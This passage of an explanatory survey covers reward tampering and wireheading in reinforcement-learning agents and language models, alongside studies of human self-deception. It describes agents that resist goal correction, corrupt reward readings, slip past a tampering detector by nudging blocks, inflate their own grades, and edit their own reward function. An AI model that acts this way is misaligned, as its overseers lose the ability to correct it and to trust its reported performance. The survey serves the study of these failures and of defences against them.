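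*A*<sub>1</sub> → Θ<sub>2</sub> → *A*<sub>2</sub> → *S*<sub>3</sub> → *R*<sub>3</sub>

This path passes through the agent's own next choice, but the refinement about information doesn't apply, because the agent may have a different goal when it makes that choice. The diagram treats its later self as another agent.

Describing the TI-ignoring agent takes two diagrams, one of the world and one of what the agent assumes about the world. In the second, *A*<sub>2</sub> doesn't depend on Θ<sub>2</sub>, so the path is broken and the agent has no reason to control the settings. Its assumption about its later self is false, but the designer built it in, and the agent didn't adopt it for the sake of reward, so the agent isn't deceiving itself.

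A designer might also build it in without noticing. When estimating the value of an action, two standard learning algorithms make different assumptions about the next one. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may therefore be naturally TI-ignoring and SARSA naturally TI-considering.

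Neither the argument for the TI-ignoring agent nor the theorem on realistic agents holds if other people can see the settings and respond to them.

### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it. Everitt and colleagues adapt a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and others, and call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no reason to stop the user from updating its goal. A strongly corrigible agent also has reason to preserve the user's ability to make updates, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse if the user later objected.

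The TI-considering agent isn't even weakly corrigible. It predicts its own behaviour correctly and follows the true-utility rule without error, but that rule gives it a reason to resist correction, because being corrected would lower its score as measured by its present goal.

The TI-ignoring agent is weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible. Suppose its reward rises with every diamond, and it can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. It will start the process even if it predicts that the user will find any diamonds beyond the first million a nuisance, because its current reward function depends on the number of diamonds and not on what the user will want later. For the same reason, it won't fix a broken channel through which the user could have changed its goal.

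A designer could try to improve the agent's behaviour through the reward function, for instance by subtracting points for stepping on a setting. The TI-ignoring agent would then take the detour around the switches. It is an open question whether this can work outside a gridworld. A designer could also have the agent ignore changes to some of its parts and consider changes to others. But to protect its goal from accidents and enemies while accepting the user's corrections, the agent would have to tell which changes come from the user.

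### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent that always uses its current reward function can still feed that function false input. If the input is a camera image, the agent can make a simple delusion box by gluing a picture of a full goal area over the lens.

Everitt and colleagues propose that the reward function should take the agent's beliefs as input instead of its latest observation. Suppose the goal area is empty and the picture shows ten diamonds. A reward function based on the image returns 10, while one based on the agent's beliefs returns 0, because the agent remembers gluing up the picture and doesn't take it as evidence of diamonds. The function could instead take the whole history of actions and observations, but it would then have to infer which observations are reliable, which an agent with a good world model has already done.

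Belief-based reward gives the agent a new thing to tamper with. It could damage its own world model so that it later concluded that the diamonds were there. The remedies for the two kinds of tampering therefore have to work together. In the paper's combined design, the agent scores a plan by

Σ *R*(*B*<sub>*k*</sub>; Θ<sub>now</sub>)

where *B*<sub>*k*</sub> is what its *present* world model would conclude from the observations it will have by step *k*. This design uses today's world model and today's reward function, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting either one.

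The design still depends on a good world model. The reward function must also be able to read the agent's beliefs, so designers may have to train it on the agent's internal representation of the world.

Whether the agent avoids evidence also depends on the shape of the reward function. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent is at least 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area, and 0 otherwise. An agent that is 95% sure will refuse to check, because checking would give it a 5% chance of finding no diamond and losing the reward. If the reward is instead the average over the states the agent thinks possible, the agent expects 0.95 whether or not it checks, so it has no reason to avoid the evidence.

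### Feedback and Demski's terms

The 2019 version of the paper also covers agents that learn their reward function from feedback while they work. In its example, the grid contains an expert, who tells the agent the right reward settings, and a fool, who tells it that rocks and diamonds are both good. An agent that takes all feedback at face value usually gets more reward by asking the fool.

Current-reward-function optimisation helps only in its TI-ignoring form. If the expert and the fool chase a TI-considering agent, it runs from both to keep the settings it started with. After one of them catches it, it runs only from the other. A TI-ignoring agent wanders until it meets one of them, so its designer needs to make the expert easier to find than the fool.

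Another proposal is to score outcomes by the feedback the user *would* have given if the agent had followed some safe policy. Asking the fool then achieves nothing, because the agent wouldn't have asked the fool under the safe policy. This requires a good model of how the user's feedback depends on the agent's behaviour, and such a model is difficult to build.

In Demski's terms, tampering with the reward function is the easy problem of wireheading, and tampering with the feedback that trains it is the hard problem. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation is what *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls an observation-utility agent. Input tampering fits neither category, but it also has an easy part and a hard part. Computing reward from a world model handles the easy part by stopping the agent from falling for tricks that the model represents. The hard part is that no agent has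 a perfect model, so the model may not represent every trick.

### REALab and decoupled approval

DeepMind's *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) moved the problem from grids to a 3D simulation with no secure channel for reward. A program computes the reward and stores it by moving a block, and the agent reads the reward as the distance between that block and a base block. Pushing the movable block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the base block also corrupts every reading after that.

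In the main task, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents that don't plan ahead. At each step a supervisor gives an action a score, called approval, that takes its long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns to prefer actions with high scores. Such an agent has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block, but if it is already next to one, it can still learn that moving the block raises its score.

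To prevent this, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. Suppose that picking up an apple deserves an approval of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but that a push adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the push. If it instead asks about a separately drawn action, and currently pushes the block half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to both scores. It then reads an average of 6 for the apple and 5 for the push. The gap is still 1, so the agent learns to prefer the apple.

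The table gives results for the apple task. An episode counts as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
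| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on a reward it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Dropping long-term planning produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed much of the remaining problem.

The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it wasn't trained on. The agent trained against the detector learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't require the supervisor to recognise tampering.

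Decoupled approval requires the corruption to affect every question equally. Uesato and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since some actions raise approval specifically for themselves. An assistant might persuade its user that whatever it is doing is wonderful. The supervisor in the experiment was also a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards, while a human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never took. Training the agents took about 100 million steps.

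These agents learn to maximise the approval they read, and the training procedure keeps tampering from looking worthwhile. They don't have to predict the world or their own later goals, whereas a current-reward-function planner does.

### Later work

*MONA* (2025) also combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved its prospects. It gets no credit for rewards that arrive later, so it has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer can't follow. Like the approval agents that moved blocks within reach, it may still exploit its reward within a single step, but *MONA* treats this as easier to fix.

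Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built current-reward-function optimisation into standard deep-learning agents. Each agent stores its experiences and trains on them, so a new experience can change what it values. When a reward differs from its prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and the other without it. It scores both copies' behaviour using its current estimates of reward and value, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

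In Opryshko and colleagues' version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, rocks are worth −1, but a switch makes each one appear to be worth +10. An agent that has learned to value diamonds predicts that training on the +10 rewards would make it push rocks. It currently estimates that this behaviour has low value, so it discards the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agents did about as well as ones trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never off by more than ε, the agent will reject any experience that would reduce that value by more than 2ε.

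The agent didn't reliably avoid tampering when it compared its behaviour only before and after a single training step, so it has to look further ahead. Its behaviour changed only once its value estimates had begun to favour tampering, and by then it approved of the change.

A simpler agent, which learned a reward model early and never updated it, matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the early model contained errors.

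The full method needs some early experience without tampering. In the task where Opryshko and colleagues tested it without such experience, it did no better than an ordinary learner. If the early estimates are wrong, the agent may also reject the experiences that would have corrected them, much as the TI-considering agent avoids its user.

One gridworld tests input tampering. The agent waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method prevented this tampering only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes, which it used to score the two copies.

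## Self-deception and the experience machine in people

A designer can set a machine's decision rule, but researchers have to infer the rule people follow from their choices. The best-known test is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

### Who would plug in

Nozick's experience machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floats in a tank. In his 1974 version you come out every two years, but in the 1989 version you stay in for life and forget that you chose to enter. The machine works perfectly, and other people can plug in too, so nobody outside needs you. Nozick expected most people to refuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism, the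 view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

The perceived-utility rule favours plugging in, because once inside you will judge that your life is going very well. But a hedonist who follows the true-utility rule will plug in too, since the machine does deliver pleasure. We therefore can't tell which rule someone follows from a decision to plug in, though a refusal is more informative if the person accepts the terms of the question.

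Many people don't accept the terms of the experience machine thought experiment. When Dan Weijers gave students the 1974 version, 84% refused the machine, but about a third of those gave reasons that contradicted the terms, such as a worry that the machine would fail. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonist's reason. Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger, Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Boris must choose permanently between the machine and reality.

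Other researchers changed the thought experiment. In de Brigard's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), a man tells you that your life so far has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the Boris story so that he would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gave Americans a scenario in which they could permanently enter a very enjoyable machine, and told some of them that in this scenario their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

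| Version | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 version (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Already inside, real life unknown (de Brigard) | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, really in prison (de Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, really a millionaire artist in Monaco (de Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
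| Permanent place (Weijers, 2018) | 140 | 42% |
| Permanent place, family and friends in their own machines (Weijers, 2018) | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real, and defended a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). The groups were so small that the difference between 46% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13% who chose reality over the machine, but that figure comes from the group whose real life was in prison. Rowland also objects that these versions only reverse the bias, since doing nothing now means staying in the machine.

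The 2018 results suggest that many respondents refuse the machine because they are attached to particular people. Their refusal is still evidence against the perceived-utility rule, because the machine would have supplied convincing and improved versions of those people.

Rowland's survey is the most direct test of the rules. Respondents chose between two lives for Boris, who would be equally happy in either and would believe that he was in reality. The perceived-utility rule gives both lives the same score, yet 73 of the 81 respondents chose reality. The encyclopedia criticises Rowland for not offering a "no difference" box, but Rowland asked people for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris loses no happiness by living in reality, so someone who thought reality mattered only slightly would still choose it for him.

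Together, the surveys are consistent with people valuing both happiness and contact with reality. Suppose someone's utility is their happiness, from 0 to 10, plus 2 if their life is real. Under the true-utility rule, they will choose reality when happiness is equal and enter a machine that makes them more than 2 points happier. Under the perceived-utility rule, they would count the 2 points for both lives, because inside the machine they would think their life was real.

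How people get the pleasure also matters. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill. According to the encyclopedia, 29% favoured the machine and 53% favoured the pill, which changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive.

### Two pills and a forgotten killing

The two pills from the comments on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* are a sharper test than Boris's case, because saving your friend instead of taking the comforting pill means a lifetime of grief for you. Choosing Boris's real life required no sacrifice. The commenter who proposed the pills had no survey showing how many people would save their friend.

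Another version of the thought experiment, about guilt instead of grief, offers you $100 to kill someone and then forget that you did it. One commenter thought very few people would accept. Another said they knew many people who would do it for $100,000, perhaps depending on the victim, and a few who would do it for $1,000. A third would refuse $100 because they would distrust the offer, since covering up a murder must cost thousands.

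The amount offered affects how to interpret the answers. Someone who accepts $100,000 may be following the true-utility rule and knowingly valuing the money more than a stranger's life, but a person following the perceived-utility rule would accept even the $100.

### Happiness as a goal or a detector

A defender of pleasant beliefs could reply that people want to be happy, so a person who takes the comforting pill gets what they wanted. Whether this is right depends on how happiness relates to utility.

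If happiness is utility itself, choosing a pleasant falsehood is no mistake, because the false belief produces what the person values. But happiness may instead be a fallible detector of utility, like a smoke alarm, and taking the battery out of a smoke alarm doesn't put out a fire. Parents feel relieved when they hear that their child is safe. A false report would bring the same relief without protecting the child.

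Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, reject attempts to equate utility with satisfaction. Utility represents what a person wants now, and people want things other than their own future feelings. Satisfaction also isn't simply having your wishes come true, because people often get what they wanted and are not satisfied.

They do think that satisfaction can help people find out which desires are worth having. Someone who enters a profession they had long wanted and dislikes it learns that the ambition may not have been worth having. A person who drugged themselves into contentment would get no such warning that their aims needed to change.

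People also want happiness for its own sake, so the perceived-utility rule isn't always a mistake. If a sugar pill relieves your headache because you think it is medicine, the relief is real, and you may not mind that the belief was false. The friend's death is different because you wanted your friend to be alive, not just to feel that they were.

### Why pleasure is hard to aim at

Even someone who cares only about happiness can't simply calculate which life would bring the most of it. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler argued against hedonism that happiness consists in getting things you already have an appetite for. Without those particular appetites, self-love would have nothing to pursue except avoiding pain.

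Kusser and Spohn turn this into a problem for decision theory. The usual method uses probabilities to work back from the outcomes you want for their own sake to the value of whatever causes them. It assumes that how much you want something affects the outcome only through what you do. Wanting the seedlings to live, for example, helps them only if it leads you to light the heater.

Pleasure violates the assumption because it depends on what a person wants as well as on what happens. Two men watch the same touchdown, and one is elated while the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman is miserable about one pregnancy but delighted about another two years later, because by then she wants a baby.

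So to work out how much to want something, you need to know how much it will satisfy you, which depends on how much you want it. In Kusser and Spohn's equation, the unknown *x* is therefore on both sides:

*x* = *U*<sub>i</sub>(*A*) + *U*(*B*) × P(*B* | *A*, *x*) + *U*(not-*B*) × P(not-*B* | *A*, *x*)

Here *x* is the total utility of *A*, *U*<sub>i</sub>(*A*) is how much you value *A* for its own sake, and *B* is the satisfaction that *A* may bring.

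Suppose that *A* is becoming a nurse. You value the job only for satisfaction, which is worth 10 if you find it and 0 if you don't. If you value the job at 5 or more, you have an 80% chance of finding it satisfying. If you value it at less than 5, you have a 20% chance, even if you do exactly the same work. The equation then has two solutions, *x* = 8 and *x* = 2, because each is the job's expected value if you value it that much.

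You could try to adopt the larger value. Kusser and Spohn doubt this would work, because people seldom know how satisfying a life would be if they wanted it more, and can't take up a desire at will. They see the equation as a standard for learning. When something no longer satisfies you, your desires have to change, but you can't work out from the equation where to look for new ones.

The circle affects anyone who wants to have certain feelings for their own sake, not just hedonists. If people could choose their desires freely, the easiest way to be satisfied would be to want whatever was going to happen anyway, much as the hedonistic chess player installs "return 1".

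### Beliefs chosen for comfort

In some economic models, people come to believe what makes them happier. In a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, workers choose an industry knowing that they will later convince themselves it is safer than it is. They may then not buy safety equipment.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) starts from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. In its model, a person holds whatever beliefs maximise their average happiness over time, counting both the anticipation and the result. The person then makes the best decisions they can, given those beliefs.

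The following example in the same style uses invented numbers. An ice-cream seller is preparing for a fair, and the real chance of sun is 50%. Making *q* trays is worth 20*q* − *q*² if it is sunny and −*q*² if it rains. A seller who puts the chance of sun at *p* expects 20*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* = 10*p*. The seller looks forward to the fair for one day and lives with the result for three.

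| Believed chance of sun | Trays made | Utility the seller expects | Real expected utility | Average over four days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 51% | 5.1 | 26.01 | 24.99 | 25.2 |
| 60% | 6 | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 28.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 9 | 27 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 0 | 25 |

Raising the believed chance from 50% to 51% adds 1.01 to the anticipation and lowers the real result by 0.01. At 52%, the gain is 2.04 and the loss is 0.04. Doubling the error roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss, so economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. The loss starts small because five trays is the best number, and small changes around the best choice make very little difference.

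The best belief here is a 75% chance of sun. If the seller spent as long looking forward to the fair as living with the result, the best belief would be certainty of sun.

Perceived utility makes up a quarter of the average, and true utility makes up the rest. Someone choosing the seller's beliefs could follow the true-utility rule with a utility function that counts the pleasure of anticipation, but the seller doesn't choose them. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process as subconscious and assume that people don't know their beliefs may be biased. A seller who could tell that their belief was false, as the more capable parcel robot could, might correct it to 50% and lose the pleasure.

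The model explains why people might buy lottery tickets, which cost little and let them dream of winning. It also predicts that people will be more accurate when mistakes do more harm. The model rules out belief in the impossible, so someone may overestimate the chance that their ticket will win but can't expect to win without a ticket.

### Excuses for giving in

Kopylov and Noor (2009), in *Self-Deception and Choice*, classify Brunnermeier and Parker's model as wishful thinking. In their terms, a wishful thinker gives up a belief when faced with contrary evidence, whereas a self-deceiver explains the evidence away. They study people who use a false belief as an excuse to give in to temptation, so the belief doesn't have to be pleasant.

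A person first decides calmly which plans for an evening to leave open, then chooses where to go, and finally chooses what to drink. A formal event offers only moderate drinking, a bar offers heavy drinking or none, and a party at home offers all three. When calm, the person prefers to drink less. Craving affects the choice directly once the drinks are there, but beforehand it can work only by prompting excuses.

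Kopylov and Noor add two axioms to the usual ones for choice under temptation:

- **Self-deception needs a motive.** If adding more options to a plan wouldn't change what the person ends up drinking, they won't talk themselves into the longer list.
- **It needs a plausible excuse.** The person can't justify choosing the bar over the party when their calm self prefers the party, which offers everything the bar does. The bar is easier to justify over the formal event, because at the bar they could drink nothing.

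They prove that the pull of a set of options *a*, at the moment of choosing where to go, must then be

*V*(*a*) = κ*U*(*a*) + λ × (the strongest craving for anything in *a*)

where *U* is the calm self's valuation and κ is at least as large as λ, which is positive. The person behaves as if tempted to relax their standards ("you only live once"), and possibly to ignore the prospect of temptation altogether.

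This formula doesn't allow people to overestimate their willpower, although "I'll go to the bar but I won't drink" is a familiar excuse. Kopylov and Noor acknowledge this, and a more general version of their model lets people exaggerate their self-control. In that version, people can be better off when a town's temptations are separate from its wholesome options, because a place that offers both gives them more excuses.

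This resembles the chess player's change of utility function, because the person comes to judge the evening by looser standards. It is not the perceived-utility rule, since the excuse isn't the reward. When calm, the person foresees the change in standards, as a realistic agent would, and may prefer to rule out the bar in advance.

### Korean characters for two cents

In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) tried to produce self-deception repeatedly in a laboratory. They recruited 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean characters.

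1. Each student classified 100 characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned 2 cents for each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group.
2. The students then saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and afterwards they classified it again. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned 2 cents.
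3. In one group, the three students with the most accurate classifications in the second round won $40. In the other, the bonus went to the three with the most accurate guesses. Nobody learned their score until the end.

The order was random, so a guess could be right only by luck. Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character they earlier classified as female. Calling it male makes the guess seem right, but it can't change the answer key and will probably cost the student 2 cents.

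| Change from the first classification | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to agree with the guess | 18.3% of trials | 23.4% of trials |
| Changed to disagree with the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

Changes that went against the guess show how often students changed their minds for other reasons. In the first group, 53% of students were significantly biased towards confirming their guesses, compared with 73% in the second. A habit of pressing the same key twice would not by itself explain why the bias was larger when the bonus was for guesses. But the bonus for classifications may also have made students more careful, which would have weakened such a habit.

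The most biased students got 66.2% of the classifications right in the first round and 62.8% in the second. At 2 cents per correct classification, the drop cost them about 7 cents each. The experiment therefore shows that people will deceive themselves when it costs them very little, which fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model. It does not show that they will do so at serious cost.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain the result by self-signalling, in which people treat their own actions as evidence of what they believe deep down. Let *a* be the value of a correct guess, *c* the value of a correct classification, and λ the weight the student gives to good news about their earnings. A student who guessed "male" but deep down is sure the character is female gives up *c* by calling it male. Calling it female would prove the guess wrong, whereas a student who always confirms learns nothing and can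 still think the guess has an even chance. The student therefore confirms the guess if

λ × *a* × ½ > *c*

If the bonus makes a correct guess worth ten times as much as a correct classification, λ has to exceed only 0.2.

A student can confirm a guess in this way without believing the answer. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years' work, who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend told her she never would, she threw her drink at him. Her announcement may not have convinced her, but she would have easily believed herself if she had said she wouldn't finish.

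The confidence ratings suggest that some students believed their answers and others did not. The moderately biased students confirmed 63% of their guesses and became more confident when they did. The strongly biased students confirmed 76%, answered quickly and gained no confidence. Chance alone would confirm about 50%, so a rate of 76% is hard to believe.

### Whether anyone held both beliefs

Under Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim's influential 1979 definition, a self-deceived person holds two contradictory beliefs at once, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for staying unaware. The philosopher Alfred Mele replies that most self-deception is just biased reasoning, which doesn't require the person to also hold the true belief.

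Gur and Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some failed to recognise their own voice, although their skin often reacted as if they had recognised it. Mele doubts that a skin reaction amounts to a belief.

In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, people held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some of them that tolerating the cold for longer after exercise was a sign of a bad heart, and told the others the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bike, most people's tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Mele argues that the wish for a healthy heart could have made them both shift their tolerance and believe that they weren't doing so. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever was shifting the tolerance had to register both the natural level and the faked one.

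The experiment doesn't settle whether the students deceived themselves. A student who answered differently in the second round may have changed their mind. The moderately biased students may have come to see the characters as their guesses suggested. The strongly biased ones may have known that a character looked female and called it male anyway, which requires only one belief and an insincere answer. The model assumes a hidden true belief, but the experiment didn't measure it or test whether the students were aware of their bias.

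Mijović-Prelec and colleagues described a stronger case in 1994, a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on the left. The patient was much quicker to deny seeing a target when one appeared there than when there was none. The speed suggests that the patient had noticed the target and stopped searching, so a single response both registered and denied it. A sceptic could still say that noticing something in this way falls short of believing it is there.

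The parcel robot avoids the puzzle because it holds its true and false beliefs at different times. People can do something similar by acting now to mislead a later self who will have forgotten the reason. Mele accepts this as genuine, intentional self-deception but thinks it is rare.

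## Language models that grade their own work

The Princeton students could make a guess look right, but an answer key still decided what they earned. A language model trained on the grades it gives itself has no such check. Training a model this way is a small step from current practice, because developers already use models' criticism of their own answers to produce training data and to improve the answers. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's grade for itself becomes its reward.

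### Why the highest grade always wins

Africa and Ting begin with a lemma. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and each step has a weight of γ relative to the one before. One action, tampering, is always available and earns an expected reward of 1 in any state. Honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. The lemma states that tampering is then better than any honest action in every state:

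1. An agent that tampers at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). No reward exceeds 1, so no plan is worth more.
2. An agent that first works honestly for one step earns at most *r* for that step, and at most γ/(1 − γ) for everything after it.
3. The difference is at least 1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to 1 − *r*.

For example, if γ is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.95, tampering throughout is worth 10, and starting with one honest step is worth at most 9.95. The difference doesn't depend on γ, so tampering also earns more for an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Short-sighted training therefore wouldn't help here, because a model can inflate a grade in a single step. It helped in REALab because the agents had to cross the room to reach the blocks, and short-sighted training gave them no reason to do so.

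Africa and Ting apply the lemma to a language model by treating each action as an answer paired with a grade from 0 to 1, and setting the reward equal to the grade. A nonsense answer graded 1 then earns more reward than a good answer honestly graded 0.8.

This proof depends mostly on the assumptions that tampering takes no effort, always succeeds and is never punished. The lemma also identifies only the behaviour that earns the most reward, which training may not find.

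### The experiment

Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how many words and phrases it shared with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

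- **External reward.** The model answers, and its reward is its true score on the task.
- **Self-grade ignored.** The model answers and then grades itself, but its reward is still the true score.
- **Self-grade as reward.** The model answers and grades itself, and the grade is its reward.

Llama's reward and accuracy on summaries both ended at about 0.20 with external reward. When it was rewarded according to its own grade, its reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05.

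In the middle condition, the model graded itself but training ignored the grade, which separates the effect of the incentive from the effect of asking for a grade. Both groups of self-graders received the same prompts, and only the source of the reward differed. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored the grade, so more than half of the inflation was present without any incentive. If Llama was about as accurate in the middle condition as with external reward, its average grade there was already around 0.75, and using the grade as the reward raised it by roughly 0.2.

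Some of the 0.55 may reflect the scoring method rather than overconfidence. A good summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low score, so a model that grades its summary fairly can still appear to inflate the grade. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the middle condition was near zero or negative. On film reviews, it rose to about 0.20 when the grade became the reward.

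Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This may be because it could already do the arithmetic and 500 rounds of training didn't destroy the ability. Africa and Ting suggest instead that a capable enough model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward to add together. That seems less likely, because a correct answer earned nothing in this condition.

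### What the training strengthens

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, compares each new reward with a running average of recent rewards. If the new reward is higher, the algorithm makes everything the model just wrote more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. Suppose the average is 0.7. If the model writes a poor summary and grades it 1, both the summary and the grade become more likely. If it then writes an excellent summary and grades it 0.5, both become less likely. Nothing in this process favours accuracy, so Llama's low accuracy doesn't show that it chose high grades over good summaries.

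Like the parcel robot that learned by trial and error to write "delivered(parcel)", Llama only seems to follow the perceived-utility rule. It doesn't have to predict its grade before it acts, and the study does not show that it reasons about how it will grade itself.

The study doesn't show self-deception either. A model that writes "1" under a bad summary may evaluate the summary as good, or it may only have learned to write "1". To tell which, researchers would need a separate measure of how the model evaluates its summaries, such as whether it chooses them over better ones when no grade is involved.

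Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive for models of this size to inflate their grades. They warn that this separation may not be enough for a model that understands its own situation. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether its developers release it, even if they didn't affect its reward. That would require foresight, which the experiment didn't test.

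### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Reward changed what Llama did, but this doesn't mean that Llama wanted reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a trained system without normally becoming its goal. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising litter and moving towards it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up litter, so the robot chooses not to, as the realistic chess player would. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

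Training selects for systems that earn high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If robots are rewarded for reaching a bin that is the only red object in the room, training also favours robots that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about other things, such as friends and food.

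Demski agreed that a system doesn't pursue reward just because someone trained it with reward, but argued that no feedback can penalise a model for predicting that feedback. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers and gets 20 of them wrong. A model that aims at the truth can agree with the grader on at most 980, while an equally capable model that aims to predict the grader can agree on all 1,000. Training on these marks may favour the second model, but it can't favour the first. The bridge-building AI and the box-and-camera argument involve the same asymmetry.

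Turner replied that the timing of rewards may matter more than what they are given for. If a system comes to value something else before it learns how its training works, later rewards may do little to change its values. Demski doubted this, with low confidence, because the mathematics of large neural networks suggests that the order of the training examples matters little. Turner's counterexample was an AI that values diamonds, finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero. Rewards could then no longer change its values, but this would work only if the AI found out in time and could change the setting.

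Another critic pointed out that the type of training algorithm doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because even a simple one such as REINFORCE can produce a network that has learned to plan, and its plans may be aimed at reward.

Turner's and Demski's main claims are compatible. Turner gives reasons why training need not produce a system that pursues reward, and Demski gives a reason why training can't reliably prevent one. How often such systems arise is an empirical question, and language models have made Turner's position harder to defend. Turner's 2022 argument depended on a system having no thoughts about reward for early training to strengthen, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner later conceded this and now considers the pursuit of reward more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it on its own.

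Turner said this prediction would be refuted if a model that had to choose between getting more reward and finishing the task chose the reward over 70% of the time across varied tasks. The model would also have to influence the reward signal itself. Passing tests with a program that doesn't solve the problem wouldn't count, because the model would only have found an unintended way to meet the specification.

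### Earlier experiments

Researchers had been building small tests of tampering for years. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) included the game with tomatoes and a bucket, which tests whether an agent will alter its observations. Another game tests whether an agent foresees the effects of modifying itself, by letting it drink whisky that makes its later moves mostly random. In 2019 Majha, Sarkar and Zagami classified the ways an AIXI-like agent can wirehead, depending on which of its parts it can reach, and demonstrated some of them in AIXIjs.

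In 2024 Denison and co-authors at Anthropic trained a language model on tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts the low rate as support for his view. But the researchers had never trained the model to edit its reward function, so even a few cases show that training on milder gaming can lead to tampering.

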